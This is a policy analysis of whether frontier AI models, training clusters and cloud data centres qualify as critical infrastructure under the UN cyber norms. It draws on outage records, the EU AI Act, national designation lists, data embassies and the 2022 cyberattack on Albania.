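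Trackers differ on when an outage ends. For 30 November, APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 30, 2026* (2026) lists a 25-minute partial outage, about half of IsAIDownNow's figure. By the end of those 25 minutes, OpenAI had reduced the errors in ordinary conversations but was still investigating problems with other features. Its updates did not give the number of people affected.

The clearest harm to essential services came from cloud outages. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud region in Virginia disrupted many websites and apps, including those of British banks and the UK tax authority. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026 did more lasting damage.

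| Event | Duration | Who lost service | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Nearly three weeks, less for some Mythos customers | All users of the two models; Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people | Anthropic's other models, or a rival's |
| ChatGPT errors, 25 November 2026 | 4 hours 24 minutes (IsAIDownNow) | Some users; number unknown | A rival's model |
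| ChatGPT errors, 30 November 2026 | 25 to 52 minutes, depending on the tracker | Some users; number unknown | A rival's model |
| ChatGPT errors, 1 December 2026 | 55 minutes (IsAIDownNow) | Some users; number unknown | A rival's model |
| Amazon cloud fault in Virginia, October 2025 | About 15 hours | Banks, public services and many apps | Another cloud region, if the customer had prepared |
| Strikes on Amazon's UAE region, March 2026 | Months, with some data lost for good | Banks, payment companies and government bodies | Another cloud region, with backups or data they could still copy |

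The comparison is somewhat unfair to the case for protecting models. None of the ChatGPT incidents was a complete outage, and the longest lasted only an afternoon in Europe. A failed AI tool could also harm a hospital without the public hearing about it. Still, banks and government bodies visibly struggled when cloud regions failed, and there is little sign that they struggled when a chatbot or frontier model failed. The evidence so far is much stronger for protecting cloud regions, and particular model services that an essential service cannot quickly replace, than for protecting frontier models as a class.

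This could change quickly. If utilities give AI more control and employ fewer people who can run the system by hand, an outage that is now a nuisance could become dangerous. Users could provide the best evidence. For example, a hospital could switch off its model for a day as an exercise and see which patients had to wait.

### Has any government designated a model?

No government appears to have publicly designated a frontier model or its developer as critical infrastructure. Some may have done so privately, because China, Australia and the United States all keep their lists of the most important facilities or organisations secret. Two former US officials told CyberScoop that they expect the government to cover leading AI companies in the future, and one of them, Matt Hayden, expects it to cover frontier models as well.

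In 2026 the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic, a leading AI developer, a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow the use of its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The label treats reliance on Anthropic as a danger to the armed forces, whereas a critical infrastructure designation would mean that the country needs to protect the company from attack.

### Why a dangerous model need not be critical

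Governments regulate frontier models mostly because of the harm the models might cause. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term that resembles the language of critical infrastructure. The category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act as adopted presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cyber security.

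The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's possible effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A government decides whether something is critical infrastructure by considering what people would lose if it stopped working. Switching off a dangerous model reduces the danger, but if the model is also critical infrastructure, switching it off causes the harm that the government wants to prevent.

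The EU's AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. It also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in running supplies of water, gas or electricity. This rule protects those supplies from faulty AI, but does not make the AI system itself critical infrastructure.

Systemic-risk classification under the EU AI Act partly overlaps with critical infrastructure designation. The European Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, and a model that thousands of businesses use is more likely to be one that someone cannot do without. The Act's cyber security duty is also the kind of protective measure that norm (g) calls for. An EU government could cite both points to support later designating a model as critical infrastructure, but it would still have to show that an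 essential service depends on the model.

The US order on Fable and Mythos was also about danger. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted it after his department reassessed what he called "diversion risks", Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. He presumably meant the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. The government was willing to see both models go offline, which suggests it did not think the country would suffer badly without them for a while.

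The word "critical" adds to the confusion, because an incident can be critical when a model does something dangerous, even if nobody depends on the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), which commented on a US proposal for testing frontier models before release, warned that "critical safety incident" needed a clear definition. It pointed out that the United States still had no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that infrastructure operators must report, four years after Congress passed the law requiring those reports.

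A model can be both dangerous and critical, as a nuclear power station is. Openly downloadable models are more likely to be dangerous without being critical. Nobody can recall the copies, which gives regulators reason to worry but also means that an attacker can do little to take the models away from people who already have them.

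## What follows from letting each state define its own critical infrastructure

No government appears to have publicly designated a frontier model as critical infrastructure, but many have rules about the data centres where models run. The rules differ so much that the same facility can be critical in one country and an ordinary business in another. The table compares four cases. In the first three, the facility is inside the jurisdiction named at the top of the column. In the fourth, that jurisdiction's government uses an AI service that runs on computers in another country.

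| Is it critical infrastructure? | UK | EU | Australia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data centre holding hospital records | Yes, under the 2024 listing | Larger providers have security duties; critical only if a government identifies the provider | Yes, if such work is its main use and the provider knows | Probably, as part of the information technology sector | Possibly; the authorities do not publish their decisions |
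| Cloud region selling inference | Yes, under the 2024 listing | As above | Only if governments and critical operators are its main customers | Probably, if essential services depend on it | Probably, if banks or government offices depend on it; unpublished |
| Laboratory's own training cluster | The listing has no exception for it, but it may not meet the official definition | Not a data centre service, though the owner may have duties for other reasons | No, unless it supports vital defence work or the minister names it | Unclear | Possibly; unpublished |
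| Government AI service hosted abroad | Not the building; the service might meet the definition | Not the building; the provider may have duties if it sells in the EU | No, because the Act excludes almost all assets abroad | Unclear; the definition has no territorial limit | Unlikely, because the law covers networks in China |

The five come closest to agreeing about the hospital records, since patients plainly depend on them. They differ most over the training cluster.

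Countries' lists of critical sectors vary. Laumann, Pericàs Riera and Weber (2023), in *Mapping the World's Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, searched the official documents of the 193 UN members and Taiwan and found that 100 of them had published a list. Information and communications technology is on 95 of the lists, and some name data centres. Research and education, probably the closest heading for a laboratory that trains models for its own use, is on only 15.

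### Does a designation bind other states?

One state's designation cannot legally bind another, because norm (f) is voluntary. It is less clear whether other governments are politically committed to accepting the designation.

The UN texts support accepting a state's own designation, because they leave each state to decide what is critical. UNIDIR points out that the Security Council took the same view in resolution 2341 of 2017. An attacker that denied a British data centre was critical would be claiming the right to make a decision that UN members had left to the UK.

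The host state decides only which of its infrastructure is critical. It cannot decide that an operation broke international law, or that a private research cluster serves the public. It should probably also use its discretion in good faith. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice held that France had to do so even though a treaty let it withhold evidence if it considered that sharing it would harm its essential interests. Norm (f) is not a treaty, but paragraph 44 of the 2021 guidance refers to national "methods of categorization", which suggests that a state should have a method. If a state first called a training cluster critical just after an attack, other governments could reasonably be sceptical.

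In practice, a designation mostly gives other states information. Officials who review a planned cyber operation, as paragraph 46 encourages, can check it against a published designation, and their government can hardly claim afterwards that it didn't know. A designation also lets a state that receives a request for help under norm (h) judge more quickly how serious the problem is.

### Facilities whose status is secret

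A state such as Australia or China might secretly designate servers on its territory as critical infrastructure. If a foreign agency deliberately destroyed those servers with malware without knowing about the designation, it would be debatable whether the agency had "intentionally" damaged critical infrastructure.

In norm (f), "intentionally" may describe only the damage, in which case it is enough that the attacking agency meant to wreck the servers and that they were in fact critical. Or the agency may also have to know that they were critical. International criminal law usually requires both intent and awareness of the relevant circumstances, but states are not criminal defendants, and the general law of state responsibility requires fault only where a particular rule does. Still, norm (f) is meant to let governments judge one another's conduct, and few would condemn a state for not knowing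 that the servers were critical if the host state had hidden this from it.

The most sensible reading seems to be that the attacker must know what the facility does, but need not know how the host state has classified it. An agency that has spent weeks inside a hospital's data centre will have seen the patient records, and will know without checking an official list that patients depend on them.

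On this reading, secrecy weakens the host state's protection only slightly when a facility's importance is obvious, but a great deal when it is not. If the United States had privately classed a training cluster as critical because its armed forces were waiting for the model, an intruder might see only a company's experiments. Once it found the intruder, the United States could protest privately, and an attacker that carried on could no longer claim ignorance, but by then the chips might already be useless.

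Secrecy may matter less if the attacker only interrupts a service, because "intentionally" may not apply to impairment at all.

### Listing too much, or nothing

The UN texts don't limit how much a state can list, and some lists are already broad. Ecuador includes its biodiversity, and Laumann and colleagues found national monuments and even "values" listed under public services. Mauritius includes tourism, which UNIDIR considers reasonable for a country that earns much of its income from visitors. A country that came to earn much of its income from AI could list training clusters for the same reason.

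A state that listed every server on its territory would gain less than it might hope, because norm (f) would still cover only operations that break international law. The norm's reference to services to the public would still exclude some of those operations. Under norm (g), the state would also be expected to protect everything on the list, which would be an enormous task. UNIDIR advises governments to limit the concept to what is truly vital, because a longer list requires governments and operators to spend more. Other states might also take this state's requests for help less seriously if they came as often for online shops as for hospitals.

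A state that lists too much would also weaken the norm for everyone else. Norm (f) is useful mainly because it marks some unlawful acts as especially serious. If every building in a country is on the list, the list gives a foreign official reviewing a planned operation no reason to avoid hospitals in particular.

Governments have some reason to limit what they designate as critical infrastructure. If the United States listed private training clusters, its agencies would find it awkward to sabotage Chinese ones. Formally, only China's designation would determine whether its clusters are critical infrastructure, but other governments would notice the inconsistency.

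The opposite problem, having no published list of critical infrastructure, is more common. In November 2023, 94 of 194 countries had not published one. In Europe, 42 of 44 countries had a list, but only 15 of 54 did in Africa and 4 of 14 in Oceania. Laumann and colleagues suspect that many of the countries without one lack the resources to regulate critical infrastructure. Valentin Weber, one of those colleagues, told the OEWG in July 2025 that the lack of published lists makes norms (f), (g) and (h) difficult to implement, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *The OEWG on ICTs 2021-2025 will convene for its eleventh (and last)*).

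Norm (g) applies even to a state that has designated no critical infrastructure, because it refers to states' critical infrastructure without requiring them to designate it. In their 2025 report, states described designation as "voluntary" but also agreed that all critical infrastructure needs protection. A country with hospitals and a power grid therefore has something to protect even if it has not listed them. Without a list, however, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the country is protecting the right things.

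A state that has not published a list of its critical infrastructure still benefits from norm (f), because the 2021 experts refused to condone attacks on categories they had not named. If only published lists counted, the norm would protect Europe far better than Africa. A state without a list could still object if malware in a data centre shut down its hospitals, but it would have much more trouble persuading others that a training cluster had been critical all along.

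### When the computers are in another country

Letting each state define its own critical infrastructure works badly for the many governments that rent computing from companies abroad, because a state can designate only infrastructure within its own jurisdiction.

Suppose Fiji's health ministry relies on a model that runs in a Sydney data centre to read chest X-rays. Fiji cannot designate the data centre. Australia might not designate it either, because its ordinary test counts Australian governments and the operators of Australian critical assets as customers, but not foreign governments. If the data centre mainly served Pacific island governments, several countries could depend on it without any state having designated it, unless the Australian minister used the power to designate it individually.

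UNIDIR's guide suggests that a state's list of critical assets can include some abroad. The United States already counts overseas companies as part of its defence industrial base, according to Laumann and colleagues. Such a list would help Fiji find out what it depends on and arrange backups. But the 2021 guidance does not give Fiji's view of a building in Sydney any special weight under norm (f).

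Fiji has a better argument if it starts with its own hospitals, which it can designate as critical infrastructure. Norm (f) covers activity that "impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure", and does not require the hacked computer to be in the same country as that infrastructure. If another state's hackers disable the servers in Sydney and Fijian doctors cannot get their scans read, the hackers have impaired hospitals in Fiji. The operation would also have to breach international law, but norm (f) does not require the breach to be against Fiji. A violation of Australia's sovereignty could be enough.

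This argument fails if Fijian radiologists can easily read the scans themselves. The attacker might also say that it knew nothing about Fiji, which would matter if "intentionally" applies to impairment.

#### What the UN texts offer user states

In the UN texts, experts and states recognise the problem but do little to solve it. In paragraph 49 of the 2021 guidance, the experts warned that cyber threats to infrastructure serving several countries could be destabilising, but wrote only that host states "could encourage" cooperation on its security. In 2025 states used stronger language, underlining "the need to protect such cross-border CI" (critical infrastructure). They did not specify who decides that it is critical, or give the countries that use it a say in the decision.

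The EU has a partial model. Pawlak (2026) explains in *A UN Effect?* that its directive on critical entities includes a special category for those that provide the same or similar essential services in six or more member states. These entities have additional obligations. But the directive exempts digital infrastructure from this part of the rules, so the category does not help users of a foreign cloud region.

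Norm (h) may be more useful in an emergency. Fiji could ask Australia for help because its own hospitals were disrupted, even though the hacked servers were in Australia. UNIDIR interprets help broadly enough that a country whose power stations are under cyber attack could ask for extra electricity as well as technicians. Fiji could similarly ask for spare computing capacity to run its model elsewhere.

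#### Data embassies

Some governments have tried to gain more control through "data embassies", which are servers abroad that have special legal protection. Estonia agreed the best-known one with Luxembourg in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important state registers in a data centre there, and the Luxembourg authorities may not enter the server room without Estonia's permission. A 2018 law in Bahrain allows a foreign customer's data in Bahraini data centres to remain subject to the law of the customer's country. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would offer foreign governments similar arrangements, with AI computing particularly in mind.

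A data embassy strengthens the user state's position. Estonia could argue that the servers in its data embassy in Luxembourg are within its jurisdiction because it owns and controls them, although the room they are in is on Luxembourg's territory. Luxembourg could make this argument unnecessary by designating the site as critical infrastructure at Estonia's request.

A third state that hacks the servers does not break such an agreement, because it is not a party to it. Data embassies also suit stored records better than commercial AI. A government that pays to use a company's model normally owns neither the chips nor the weights, and may share both with thousands of other customers.

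### What governments cited after the attack on Albania

The 2022 cyberattack on Albania shows how governments invoke norm (f) to condemn another state. On 15 July, hackers attacked Albanian government systems, and Albania shut down access to many of its online services. In September, Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations, which no country had done over a cyberattack before, according to USIP's *Albania Cuts Ties with Iran Over Cyberattack*.

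Albania had a formal list it could have cited. Under its *Law No. 2/2017 on Cybersecurity* (2017), the Council of Ministers approves a list of critical information infrastructures and updates it at least every two years. The Council had approved one in a decision of 15 July 2020, exactly two years before the attack. Albania's energy regulator, ERE, still referred to that decision in its *Regulation on Cyber Security* (2025).

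In the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022), the United States accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. It explained that "Albania views impacted government networks as critical infrastructure", and said the attack had destroyed government data and disrupted public services. The United States thus accepted its ally's view without mentioning the list or asking for documentation. It also left out norm (f)'s condition that the activity breach international law.

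Britain based its condemnation entirely on the harm to the public. The UK government's *UK condemns Iran for reckless cyber attack against Albania* (2022) lists the services that people lost, including those for paying utility bills, booking medical appointments and enrolling children in school. It mentions neither norm (f) nor critical infrastructure in Albania. Other allies emphasised daily life too. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Iran’s malicious cyber activity affecting Albania* (2022) refers to the shutdown of online public services, while NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council Concerning the Malicious Cyber Activities* (2022) refers to both an attack on "national information infrastructure" and disruption to citizens' lives.

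Iran denied responsibility. Its spokesperson said it condemned using cyberspace to attack other countries' infrastructure, according to Crisis Group. In its denial, Iran did not argue that government websites fall outside critical infrastructure.

In May 2025, Czechia accused China of hacking an unclassified network at the Czech foreign ministry and pointed out that the ministry was designated critical infrastructure. But norm (f) does not cover ordinary spying, so the designation made the accusation sound graver without bringing the operation under the norm.

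A few statements cannot establish a general practice, and most of these came from allies of the victim. But they suggest that a government can win support without a published list if it can describe what people lost. A government could make a statement like Britain's after an attack on a cloud region that ran a health service's booking system, but it is hard to think what loss it could describe after an attack on a private training cluster.

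### Published lists and private notification

Laumann and colleagues want every state to publish its critical sectors, and UNIDIR also recommends that states share them.

Some governments fear that a list would show attackers what to target, or imply that attacking anything else is acceptable. Laumann and colleagues answer that a list of broad sectors does not reveal where facilities are, and that countries with lists have not suffered more attacks than those without. The first point is convincing, especially for AI, since companies advertise their largest campuses. The second is weaker, because they set out to catalogue lists, not to measure attacks. European countries also differ from those without lists in many ways that could affect how often hackers attack them.

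Broad lists of critical sectors, however, give little indication of whether AI is covered. A foreign government would not know whether "information and communications technology", which can mean anything from submarine cables to broadcast media, included an AI laboratory's training cluster. A host state that wanted others to treat the cluster as critical would have to be more specific.

A state could privately tell selected governments which category of facilities or particular site it considers critical, using the directory of national contact points for cyber security that the UN has had since May 2024. This would show a rival's intelligence service what the host state values most, but India and Pakistan have accepted a greater risk. They have exchanged the locations of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. Unlike norm (f), that agreement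 is binding and mutual, so a government might want a similar promise before naming its most important AI sites.

### A shared minimum list

States could also agree on a few sectors that are critical everywhere. Laumann and colleagues suggest starting with the most common ones, such as energy, transport, finance and health, or including all ten categories from their study.

Weber (2023), in *How German (Cyber)diplomacy Can Strengthen Norms in a World of Rule-Breakers*, proposes a much narrower commitment, in which the EU's member states, the United States and China would promise not to conduct any peacetime cyber operations against one another's electrical grids, early-warning satellites and nuclear command systems. This would go beyond norm (f) by ruling out espionage as well as sabotage, because a government that found an intruder in such a system might think war was coming. AI data centres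 are not on Weber's list, although they would benefit indirectly from safer grids.

A common list could set only a minimum, to which each state could add. This would answer the main objection to such a list, which is that it would take away each state's right to decide. A minimum list could still encourage attackers to treat everything else as less important, but states could repeat the 2021 experts' statement that they do not condone attacks on other categories.

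States might be able to agree on a list of traditional sectors. The version of the norm that China proposed in July 2026 names energy, transport, water and finance, each of which is on at least three-quarters of the lists that Laumann and colleagues found. States would find it much harder to agree to add AI. Without that addition, a shared data centre would still benefit from the norm when it worked for a bank or a power company, but a training cluster would not.

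### Judging a facility by what it does

Another remedy is to read norm (f) by function, so that a facility counts as critical if people depend on it for an essential service, whether or not anyone has listed it. Governments did something close to this after the attack on Albania. This reading also fits paragraph 46, which separately mentions the delivery of essential public services.

This reading would help states that have no list and those that rent computing abroad. It would also make secrecy less of a problem, since an attacker would have to consider what a building does. Pawlak suggests that the EU's lists of critical sectors could guide European operators when another state has not revealed which sectors it considers critical. He adds that the EU's statements about attacks on Germany, Czechia, Ukraine and Australia indicate what it considers off limits.

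Critics could object that this lets outsiders decide what is essential to someone else's society. The attacker would be the first to judge whether its own target was essential, and would have reason to underestimate the harm. It might also be unable to tell which of a cloud region's thousands of customers are hospitals.

These objections are serious if a facility's function replaces the host state's decision as the test, but less so if function is only an additional way to qualify. Facilities that provide an obvious public service would then count without any announcement, and the host could designate others. The less obvious a facility's importance, the more the host would need to explain. It might need to say nothing about a hospital's data centre, but for a training cluster it would need to announce the designation before an attack and give a reason that other governments could assess.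 Norm (f)'s other conditions would still apply.

States are unlikely to agree formally on any of these remedies soon. In 2025 they could not finalise a voluntary checklist for carrying out the existing norms, and Pawlak reports that Russia, Iran and Cuba consider implementation "overemphasized". The EU still supports the checklist. The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered at the Global Mechanism in July, encouraged other states to share how they apply the norms, as the EU had just done. Any government could respond by explaining whether it considers AI facilities critical and whether it would extend the same protection to similar facilities in other countries.
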